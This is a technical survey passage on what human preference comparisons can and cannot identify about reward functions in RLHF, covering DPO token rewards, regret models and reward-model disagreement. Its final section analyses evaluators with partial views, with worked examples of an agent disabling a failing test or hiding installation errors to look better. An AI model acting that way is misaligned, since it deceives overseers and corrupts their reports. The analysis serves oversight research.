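lead to the same behaviour as $r$. If the assistant in the table chose its actions in this way, it would ask first 69% of the time with either column of rewards. Rawat and Rust trace the finding that behaviour alone does not determine rewards to Hotz and Miller, to Rust's own work of 1994, to Ng and colleagues, and to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar.

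The econometric remedy also resembles the empty fragment. If the researcher knows the reward of one action in each state, the choice probabilities determine the rewards of all the other actions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers that assumes stopping has a reward of zero. They warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous", because a wrong one still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions for a new environment.

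Researchers already knew in 2022 that step rewards are underidentified and that shaping describes the ambiguity. But the theorems on comparisons do not follow from the econometric ones, because the data differ in two ways. A judge who compares finished trajectories doesn't have to plan, so the researcher needs no model of planning and no transition probabilities. Comparisons can also distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 for the two outcomes cause the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 1. Comparing a trajectory that contains one outcome with a trajectory that contains the other can distinguish these cases.

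The remedies also differ. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent in two environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, if the transition probabilities differ enough. Changing only the probabilities doesn't help with comparisons of trajectories, because a trajectory's return doesn't depend on how likely it was. New starting states do help. If conversations could also begin just after the question, annotators could compare a careful reply there with answering at once, and only the shared $k$ would remain free. But annotators would face the same difficulty as in comparisons across prompts, because the two replies respond to different situations.

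### Rewards for single tokens

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a step to reinterpret DPO, originally derived for whole responses. It does not discount later rewards, which is outside the assumptions of Skalse and colleagues, but the argument about potentials still works because every response ends.

In this example, a summary gives a salary of either 38k or 250k and then stops. The reference model writes each figure half the time, and people choose the summary with the correct figure, 38k, 75% of the time. The table shows two sets of token rewards that fit these choices when $\beta = 1$.

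| Token | Reward only at the end | DPO's implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| 38k | 0 | 0.41 |
| End of the summary with 38k | 1.10 | 0 |
| 250k | 0 | −0.69 |
| End of the summary with 250k | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary RLHF uses the first set of rewards, apart from the KL penalty. The second set puts the whole difference on the figure. The trajectories' total rewards differ by 1.10 under both sets, so the comparisons cannot distinguish the two sets.

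Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent token rewards contains one of DPO's form:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the best achievable reward from the unfinished text $s$, net of the KL penalty. DPO therefore uses the value function as its potential. It had one normalisation per prompt for whole responses, but has one per unfinished text at the token level, because the next-token probabilities must sum to one. The free potential corresponds to adding the same number to the network's raw scores for all possible next tokens. This leaves the tokens' probabilities unchanged, but changes the rewards that the scores imply if we read them as long-run values.

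Economists are wary of this normalisation, which defines the reward as the logarithm of the observed choice probability. Rawat and Rust point out that such a reward fits any behaviour perfectly but generally differs from the true reward. DPO's implied reward uses the same formula, with the probability measured relative to a reference model. Rawat traces DPO back to McFadden's choice model through Rust's dynamic version of it.

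Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO can nevertheless learn which tokens made a response good or bad (credit assignment). They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, then gave it a summary about a job offer in which they had inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level. The implied rewards changed mainly at the two errors. The researchers present this as a qualitative observation, and a handful of examples is too few to establish how reliable it is.

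The comparisons support such a reading if credit means a token's advantage, which is how much the token improves or worsens the prospects for the rest of the response. Shaping leaves the advantage unchanged, so given the reference model and $\beta$, enough comparisons of whole responses determine it. DPO's implied reward is an estimate of this advantage. The comparisons do not determine whether a token was bad in itself or only made a bad ending more likely. If a proof goes wrong in its second line, a reward function that penalises that line can fit the comparisons as well as one that penalises the false conclusion. In real data most responses appear in very few comparisons, so even the estimated advantages depend heavily on how the network generalises.

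*RED* (2024) describes a method that uses this freedom to spread a reward model's score over the tokens of a response, so that training gets feedback before the response ends. The token rewards add up to the original score, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, and the best policy stays the same. Any gain must therefore come from easier training, because the annotators' choices contain no evidence for one way of spreading the score over another.

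## When the remaining ambiguity changes the learned policy

Comparisons don't determine which token of a summary earned the reward, or how answers to different prompts compare. Neither gap changes the policy that ordinary RLHF aims for, because every reward that fits the comparisons leads to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance, meaning that a change in the reward function doesn't change the result of using it. Ambiguity does harm only when two rewards that fit the data equally well give different results.

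### Matching data to uses

Write $f(r)$ for what unlimited data would show if $r$ were the true reward, and $g(r)$ for the result that a developer wants to compute. The data are sufficient for that use if, for all rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$,

$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2).$$

Suppose $f(r)$ is the set of choice probabilities between answers to the same prompt. The condition holds if $g(r)$ is the best answer to each prompt. It fails if $g(r)$ is the list of answers with a positive reward, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt can change the list without changing any choice probability.

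Skalse and colleagues write this condition as $f \le g$. They also use it to compare kinds of data, where it means that $f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$. Anything computed from $f$ is at least as ambiguous as $f$. For example, noisy comparisons show which trajectory most people choose, so they are no more ambiguous than error-free comparisons.

The order is partial because two kinds of data can each determine something that the other leaves ambiguous. Exact returns do not determine potential shaping. Exact long-run values, meaning the return from taking an action and then acting optimally, determine only the action's average reward over the states it may lead to. Having both rules out shaping, because a shaping term that left all those averages unchanged would need $h(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ for every state and action. The largest value of $|h|$ would then be at most $\gamma$ times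 itself, and therefore zero.

In a fixed environment, unlimited noisy comparisons of full trajectories are enough to find the best policy, but error-free comparisons are not always enough when actions have uncertain outcomes.

### How much the best policy tolerates

Skalse and colleagues describe every reward function that has the same best policies as $r$. To construct one, pick any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, with zero at terminal states, and choose new rewards $r'$ so that

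$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action under $r$. The numbers $\Psi(s)$ then become the best returns available under the new reward. The best actions reach them and all other actions fall short, by any amount.

Take the assistant from the previous section, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and set $\Psi$ to 3 at the start and 2 after the question.

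| Step | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Ask a question | 1 | 1.2 |
| Careful reply after the question | 0 | 2 |
| Careless reply after the question | −1 | −50 |

Asking and then replying carefully now returns $1.2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3$, slightly more than answering at once, so the best policy is unchanged. Noisy comparisons would easily distinguish the two columns. They contain much more information than a developer needs to find the best policy.

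Fewer changes to the rewards leave the learned policy unchanged under KL-penalised training. If the reference model writes careful and careless replies equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy is careful 73% of the time after the question under the original rewards and almost always under the new ones. Potential shaping still leaves the policy unchanged, because it changes the long-run values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

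In practice, training may not reach the best policy, so it helps if the learned reward ranks all policies correctly. Skalse later proved that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling, and changes that preserve each action's average reward. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories leave only potential shaping and the rewards of steps that never occur undetermined, and neither affects the ranking.

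### When the environment changes

These results assume that the policy will act in the environment where people gave their feedback. Suppose instead that the environment changes, and write $p_1(s'\mid s,a)$ and $p_2(s'\mid s,a)$ for the old and new probabilities of reaching $s'$. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues concerns data that reveal only each action's average reward under $p_1$. For any function $L(s,a)$ whatsoever, some reward $r'$ fits such data perfectly and yet satisfies

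$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_2}\big[r'(s,a,s')\big] = L(s,a)$$

wherever $p_1$ and $p_2$ differ.

Suppose that after the assistant asks a question, half the users clarify their request, for a reward of 2, and half leave, for a reward of 0, so the average reward is 1. Among new users, 60% clarify. Rewards of 496 for clarifying and −494 for leaving also average 1 among the old users, but they average 100 among the new ones. Rewards of −504 for clarifying and 506 for leaving again average 1 among the old users, but −100 among the new ones. The proof generalises this example by using the fact that two different probability distributions over next states are linearly independent, so there are always rewards that give any chosen average under the old distribution and any other under the new one.

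The rewards in the example are extreme. The theorem does not allow a limit on their size, but knowing one would narrow the possible averages among the new users. If every reward lies between −10 and 10, that average must be between −0.8 and 2.8.

This problem also depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, asking a question has a single reward, and there is nothing to redistribute between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction is an assumption about what people value. It also leaves some problems with transfer. A shaping term for such rewards contains the old transition probabilities, so it may no longer be a shaping term once they change.

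Data on how an expert behaves is too ambiguous for transfer to an environment with different transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues conclude this about a very wide range of data, but their theorem does not cover noisy comparisons of full trajectories, which can distinguish the different outcomes of one action. These comparisons determine the reward up to potential shaping, which preserves the best policy under any transition probabilities.

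Two limits remain. The comparisons don't determine rewards for steps that become possible only in the new environment, and the discount factor must stay the same. The previous section's altered rewards for the assistant, 10 for asking and −10 for a careful reply, fit all comparisons at $\gamma = 0.9$. If a developer then trains without discounting, asking and then replying carefully returns 0 instead of 1, so the policy answers immediately, which returns 0.5.

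### A gamble, a constant and an unknown discount factor

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examine the usual assumption that people compare clips by their summed reward. They describe three situations where different combinations of reward and discount factor fit the same comparisons but can lead to different best policies.

For example, suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a bet with even odds of losing 10 and winning a prize. The agent should take the bet if the prize is 11, since the bet is then worth 0.5 on average, but refuse it if the prize is 9, since it is then worth −0.5. In both cases, a judge who never errs ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the comparisons are consistent with either prize.

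Logistic noise would distinguish the two prize values in principle. With a noise scale of one, people would choose the safe outcome over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Hardly any dataset could measure such rates. Asking an error-free judge whether to take the bet would distinguish the two values with one question.

The problem can also arise without chance. Suppose a robot can finish a task in one step with a penalty of 10 or in two steps with a penalty of 1 each. The two-step route is better, but the one-step route would be better if the smaller penalties were 6 each. Error-free comparisons of single steps can't distinguish these cases, because they show only that the step with the penalty of 10 is the worst.

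Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when episodes can end early. Suppose each step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If we add 2 to every step's reward, each step has a reward of 1, and the best policy never reaches the goal. As in the previous section, we cannot detect such a constant from comparisons of equally long clips, even if the comparisons are noisy. Knox and colleagues report that in grid worlds where episodes could end early, learning from summed reward failed badly until they added a workaround. They suspect that this is partly why researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

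The remaining case is an unknown discount factor. One route earns 1 immediately, and another earns 2 after two steps that earn nothing. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the delayed reward is worth 1.62 and the agent should wait, but at $\gamma = 0.6$ it is worth only 0.72. Comparisons of single steps contain no information about $\gamma$, since discounting starts with the second step. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that $\gamma$ is known. Knox and colleagues point out that RLHF for language models compares single steps, treating each whole response as one step. Not knowing $\gamma$ is harmless if the episode ends with the response, but not if developers use the same reward to train an assistant over a long conversation.

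### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

As an alternative, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\zeta) = \sum_t \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P(\zeta \succ \zeta') = \sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\zeta') - \mathrm{regret}(\zeta)\big).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the best expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$. With a prize of 11, taking the bet has no regret whether the agent wins or loses, while playing safe has a regret of 0.5. A judge of this kind therefore prefers even a lost bet to playing safe. With a prize of 9 the preference reverses, so the comparisons reveal the right decision in both cases.

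Unlimited comparisons by regret provably identify the set of best policies, as long as the clip with less regret wins more than half the time and ties split evenly. The preference probabilities don't have to follow a logistic curve. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is a best action. The clips that no other clip beats therefore show all the best actions in every state, and the best policies are the ones that use only those actions. This also holds when the comparisons are noiseless and when the discount factor is unknown.

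The regret model works because people's comparisons already contain information about what the developer wants the policy to learn. To compare two clips by regret, people must know the best action in every state they see. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic where people lack expertise. Their model also assumes that people favor a good decision even when it turns out badly.

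Another drawback of comparing by regret is that the transfer theorem applies, because regret depends on rewards only through long-run values. The theorem doesn't apply to comparisons by return. With a 50% chance of winning, prizes of 11 and −10 give the bet an average of 0.5, as do prizes of 1 and 0, so someone who judges by regret makes the same choices in both cases. If the chance of winning then falls to 40%, the bet is worth −1.6 with the first pair of prizes and 0.4 with the second.

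### Which model people follow

Knox and colleagues tested both models on choices made by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

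On choices held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Rewards learned from all the choices led to nearly optimal policies under both models, but with only about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model succeeded more often.

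The researchers gave summed reward an advantage by collecting some of the pairs specifically to help that model. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than random ones. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people consider where a clip is heading. But because the workers knew the true rewards and every move had a predictable result, it doesn't test whether they would prefer a good decision that turned out badly.

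Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried instead to make people's choices fit the model. They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, trained them to judge by one of these, or changed only the question. In the last case, they replaced the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with one asking which path had better immediate outcomes (for summed reward) or which reflected better decision-making (for regret).

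| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Choices closer to target? | Policies from learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Showing the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training on a different game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
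| Training on a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |

In the third row, training people to judge by summed reward made their choices fit the model, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems of summed reward, which can leave the best policy undetermined even when people's choices fit the model.

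They also tested the wording in a game with random outcomes, where a vehicle entering a tunnel came out at a random place. Neither question significantly moved people towards the model it was meant to promote, and one moved them towards a different model. The results on training and wording are preliminary because each group had only nine or ten people, but they suggest that the instructions given to annotators affect which reward a developer can learn.

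### Uses that do not tolerate a shift per prompt

For language models, the remaining ambiguity matters mainly when adding a function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the reward changes the result. It doesn't change the policy learned by KL-penalised training or which of several answers to a prompt is picked as best. It also doesn't change how an average of several reward models ranks those answers, although the average depends on each model's unit.

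Other ways of combining reward models do not tolerate the shift. Suppose three models score answers A and B as (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Two of the three prefer A, and so does the median, by 1 to 0. If we add 10 to both scores of the first model, it fits the comparisons just as well, but the medians become 1 for A and 2 for B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, conclude that medians and minimums are meaningless if each model can choose its own constants. They add a small penalty on

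$$\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero without affecting their difference. This puts models trained on the same pairs on a common level. Like the earlier convention of making each pair sum to zero, it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

Developers compare scores across prompts when they use a reward model to filter training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this kind of filtering on 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores. The average rating was 2.83 for all answers and between 3.20 and 3.33 for the selected ones. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other answers to the same prompt. This preserves every ranking within a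 prompt, but when they selected the top 30% again, the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33.

Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and they lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33. Their scores therefore contained useful information about how prompts compare, even though comparisons within prompts don't constrain those differences. This information presumably came from pretraining or from the way the networks generalise. A number that the data leave undetermined can still be informative, but checking its accuracy requires another kind of data.

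Ratings can supply each prompt's overall reward level, which comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models that were identical except that some also learned each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models that learned the average selected answers rated 0.12 higher, although they ranked answers within a prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). Someone choosing between the models with a benchmark that tests only rankings within prompts would have picked the worse one for filtering.

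### Disagreement between models that fit equally well

Reward models can also disagree about answers to the same prompt, which $c(x)$ cannot explain. If the disagreement could survive unlimited comparisons of the same kind, the reward is not identifiable from those data. If it would disappear, the actual data include too few comparisons of the relevant answers. Answers that the developer's procedure never collects are a borderline case, because more of the same data wouldn't help, but asking the usual question about those answers would.

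Eisenstein and colleagues measured how large such disagreements can be. They pretrained five copies of a T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. At the largest size, the 25 reward models predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy and 40% if they did not.

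Not all of these disagreements are harmless, though some may be near-ties. When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, scores from models built on other pretrained copies improved only about three quarters as much as its own. Training a policy against one reward model reduced agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty. Averaging five reward models with different pretraining raised from 85% to 90% the share of chosen summaries that a larger model rated above the original policy's.

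In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the base model instead of the seed. They trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on the same preferences with the same settings, then used them to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships and love. Ten leading public reward models showed the same pattern.

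The gap narrowed as the preference data grew from 13,000 pairs to about 100,000. This suggests that thin coverage caused it, since there is no reason for more comparisons to reduce a difference that doesn't affect their outcomes. Preference datasets presumably contain few one-word answers to such questions, so the models rely on what they learned in pretraining. But 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen, a third model family, and those based on Gemma or Llama. A developer with a fixed dataset may be unable to tell an unidentifiable difference from one that would take millions of comparisons to remove.

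### Small average errors and large losses

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) study how thin coverage affects whether a small average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. If every action in every state has nonzero probability in the data, a small enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions under which a learned reward can stay within that error and the policy trained on it can still be bad.

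In the one-step case, if an answer makes up a share $p$ of the data and the average error is $\epsilon$, the error on that answer can be as large as $\epsilon/p$. With $p = 0.001$, an average error of 0.001 allows an error of 1 on that answer. To guarantee a small error on every answer, the average error must therefore be well below the share of the rarest answer, but a language model can produce so many answers that most have a share close to zero.

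Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a million times. That answer's true reward is −10, but the reward model gives it 13.8. All other answers have a reward of 0. The average error over the reference model's answers is only 0.000024. But with $\beta = 1$ the KL-penalised policy multiplies the harmful answer's odds by $e^{13.8}$, about a million, so it gives that answer about half the time. A developer who collects 100,000 pairs of answers from the reference model has about an 82% chance of never seeing the harmful one.

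The reward in this example is identifiable, because unlimited comparisons would include the harmful answer often enough to reveal its low reward. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, so they do not cover this kind of failure.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed a milder version of it. About 8% of the answers in their assistant data were lists, and the share was nearly the same for chosen and rejected answers. After the policy was trained against the average of five reward models, about half of its answers were lists. Most of the five models had the same bias, so their agreement did not reveal it. Annotators could correct this by making new comparisons between lists and ordinary answers from the trained policy, but no number of comparisons within prompts would determine the constants $c(x)$.

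## Comparisons by evaluators who see only part of what happened

All the results so far assume that evaluators know what they are comparing, but sometimes they don't. In an early RLHF experiment from 2017, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with AI agents that run many commands and then show them a short log.

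*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what comparisons can identify when annotators see only part of what happened. In the work on hidden context, by contrast, annotators had information that the reward model lacked. The agent may also lack information, a separate problem that *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats by estimating the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

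### Averaging over what might have happened

The judge sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, instead of the trajectory $\xi$ that produced it. Write $B(\xi\mid o)$ for the probability that the judge gives to $\xi$ after seeing $o$. The judge then values $o$ at its believed return,

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_\xi B(\xi\mid o)\,G(\xi).$$

The probabilities form a matrix $B$ with one row for each observation and one column for each trajectory, and $BG$ is this matrix times the vector of true returns. With a known noise scale of one, the judge chooses between observations with probability

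$$P(o\succ o') = \sigma\big((BG)(o)-(BG)(o')\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with believed returns as utilities, so unlimited comparisons determine $BG$ up to one constant. Suppose another return function $\tilde G$ fits the same choices. Then $B\tilde G = BG + c$ for some constant $c$. Each row of $B$ sums to one, so multiplying a constant vector by $B$ leaves it unchanged, and therefore $B(\tilde G - G - c) = 0$. In other words,

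$$\tilde G = G + G' + c \qquad\text{with}\qquad BG' = 0.$$

The theorem of Lang and colleagues adds that $G'$ must be a return function that some step rewards can produce. If $\Gamma$ is the map from step rewards to returns, the undetectable changes, apart from the constant, are exactly

$$\ker B \,\cap\, \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $\ker B$ contains everything that $B$ sends to zero and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains every return function that comes from step rewards. Comparisons determine the returns up to a constant exactly when this set contains only zero. A judge who sees everything has the identity matrix as $B$, which gives the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues.

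The ambiguity here is in the returns, so it can change which policy is best, unlike potential shaping, which changes step rewards without changing the best policy.

### Two outcomes with the same log

Suppose a programming assistant has to deal with a failing test. It can repair the bug (return 2), disable the test (−3), or admit failure (0). The first two outcomes produce the same message, that all tests pass. A judge who sees this message thinks a repair is 80% likely. Then

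$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-3\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad BG=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the judge prefers the message to an admission of failure 73% of the time. Since $B$ sends $(1,-4,0)$ to zero, we can subtract twice this vector from $G$ without changing any choice. The result is $(0,5,0)$, which makes disabling the test the best outcome. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, and neither does knowing the 80% exactly.

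Each observation is in effect a lottery over hidden outcomes, with odds set by the judge's beliefs. Choices between lotteries can determine the outcomes' returns, but only if the lotteries mix the outcomes in different proportions. Suppose that after seeing a second kind of log, the judge thinks a repair and a disabled test are equally likely, and that the log itself doesn't affect the returns. The judge then expects a return of −0.5. Together with the first log, this gives two equations for the two unknown returns, which are 2 for a repair and −3 for a disabled test.

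The same thing happens in an example from the paper where two hidden states look alike but tend to last for different lengths of time. After a short gap in the observations, the judge thinks one state is more likely. After a longer gap, the judge thinks both are equally likely. The two gaps together determine both rewards.

If each trajectory determines its observation and two trajectories produce the same one, $B$ has fewer rows than columns, so it sends some nonzero change in the return function to zero. When people judge whole responses as single steps, every return function is possible, so nothing rules out that change. With several steps, returns must be sums of rewards, which may rule it out.

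Lang and colleagues give an example in which an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing Python. Because rewards add up over states, stopping is better than a visible failure by the same amount with or without Python. The judge can see both outcomes without Python, and the failure with Python, so comparisons determine the return of stopping after Python. That return and the believed return of the silent log then determine the return of a silent success. The argument would fail if the judge minded a failed attempt more after Python was installed.

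Randomly misperceiving outcomes harms identifiability less than being unable to tell them apart at all. Suppose two equally common outcomes have returns of −1 and 2, and the judge perceives each correctly two thirds of the time. A judge who knows this error rate expects a return of 0 after perceiving the worse outcome and 1 after perceiving the better one. When comparing the two outcomes, the judge would choose the better one 95% of the time with full information, but does so only 58% of the time here. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would estimate the gap in returns at 0.31. A developer who knows the error rate and the judge's beliefs can recover the true gap of 3, even without knowing what the judge perceived in each comparison.

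### Training as if the judge had seen everything

Ordinary RLHF treats choices between logs as choices between the trajectories behind them. If each trajectory determines what the judge sees, its fitted return is the return the judge believes it has, based on that observation. In the programming example, repairing the bug and disabling the test both get a fitted return of 1.

Suppose an attempted repair works 60% of the time and otherwise ends in an admission of failure. Attempting it is truly worth 1.2 on average, but its fitted value is only 0.6, while disabling the test has a fitted value of 1, so the trained policy disables the test. The judge could not fix this by answering differently. If the passing message gets a positive fitted return, disabling the test beats attempting a repair, and if it gets a negative one, admitting failure at once beats attempting one. Lang and colleagues use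 an example with this structure to show that sometimes no set of choices by the judge would lead ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

They name two ways in which such training goes wrong. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which believed returns exceed true ones, counting trajectories without an excess as zero. Its underestimation error is the same average for shortfalls. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows:

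- **deceptive inflation** if its overestimation error is larger and it looks better to the judge;
- **overjustification** if its underestimation error is smaller and it is actually worse.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Both failures occur in an example where an agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The return is 11 for success, 1 for stopping, −4 for a visible failure, and −5 for a failure hidden by suppressing error messages. Stopping and a hidden failure leave the same log, which doesn't mention CUDA. In the first case below, the installation works 50% of the time, and a judge who sees that log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the second case, these figures are 10% and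 90%.

| Action | First case: true value | First case: judged value | Second case: true value | Second case: judged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, ordinary RLHF leads to deceptive inflation. The policy hides errors because the judge values a hidden failure at −2 and a visible one at −4. Hiding errors would no longer be advantageous if the judge's suspicion rose above 83%. But in the second case, training with a very suspicious judge leads to overjustification. The judge undervalues stopping, which is the best action, so the trained policy makes a visible attempt that will probably fail.

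Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever ordinary RLHF prefers a worse policy to a truly best one, provided that each trajectory always produces the same observation. The proof uses the identity

$$\text{judged value} - \text{true value} = \text{overestimation error} - \text{underestimation error}.$$

The trained policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. Its overestimation error must therefore be larger, its underestimation error smaller, or both. The theorem also covers DPO. It describes estimation errors more than deception, since a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without intending to deceive.

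The errors would disappear if the judge knew the policy and reasoned correctly about it. A judge who knew that the assistant always disables failing tests would value the passing message at −3. Judges are unlikely to know the policy this well, especially during training. A belief that 80% of passing messages come from repairs may be accurate at first and become wrong as training changes the policy.

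### Modelling the judge's beliefs

A developer who knows $B$ can include it in the loss, so that the reward model predicts choices from believed returns. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated judge in two settings of the CUDA example and two of the NumPy example. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, and the corrected method found it in three.

The exception was the first case in the table, where the agent still hid errors under the corrected method. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppresses error messages, so the judge's choices determine only an average of the two returns. If the judge thinks both ways of succeeding are equally likely, returns of 21 with suppression and 1 without it fit the choices as well as returns of 11 for both. In theory, some ambiguity should also have remained in the second case, and the authors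 attribute the good result there to luck.

Modelling beliefs correctly removes the error of treating logs as trajectories, but it leaves the ambiguity in $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$, and the result can be worse than that of ordinary RLHF. Suppose two outcomes look the same to the judge, who thinks them equally likely, and both have a return of 0, while a third, visible outcome has a return of 1. Ordinary RLHF gets all three returns right. Returns of 10, −10 and 1 fit the corrected loss equally well, but they would make the first outcome the best. A developer who uses the corrected loss therefore needs a way to choose among the returns that fit, or a policy that is cautious about all of them.

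In practice, nobody knows $B$ exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns. How large the errors in the returns are depends on how well the observations separate the outcomes. In the misreading example, suppose we infer the true gap from the gap between believed returns. Assuming the judge is right 70% of the time, when the real figure is two thirds, gives a gap of 2.5 instead of 3. But if the judge is right only 51% of the time, assuming 52% halves the estimated gap.

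### Beliefs about features

People don't assign probabilities to every sequence of commands that an agent might have run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. A trajectory has true feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, the evaluator believes in strengths $\epsilon(o)$ after seeing $o$, and both use the same unknown weights $w$:

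$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)\cdot w, \qquad \text{judged value of } o = \epsilon(o)\cdot w.$$

A change in $w$ is undetectable if it alters no judged value, and it matters if it alters the return of some trajectory. If every $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the believed feature lists $\epsilon(o)$, no undetectable change matters. The main theorems assume that evaluators report exact values, and an appendix covers evaluators who make choices instead.

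In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four programs and misses the only security flaw among them. The ratings then contain no information about the weight of security flaws, so even a return function that rewards flaws fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth program with a flaw that the evaluator notices solves the problem. If this program gets −3, and the program with the missed flaw gets 1 but otherwise looks the same to the evaluator, the weight of a flaw must be −4. The developer can then correct the rating of 1 to −3, which requires the developer to know that the evaluator missed the flaw but doesn't require the evaluator to ever find it.

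Lang and Forré also weaken the requirement that the developer know the evaluator's features and beliefs exactly. It is enough to have a model that covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true returns and judged values that the true model allows. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any weights that fit the evaluator's feedback give the correct returns. A model covers the true one if the same linear map turns its features into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened.

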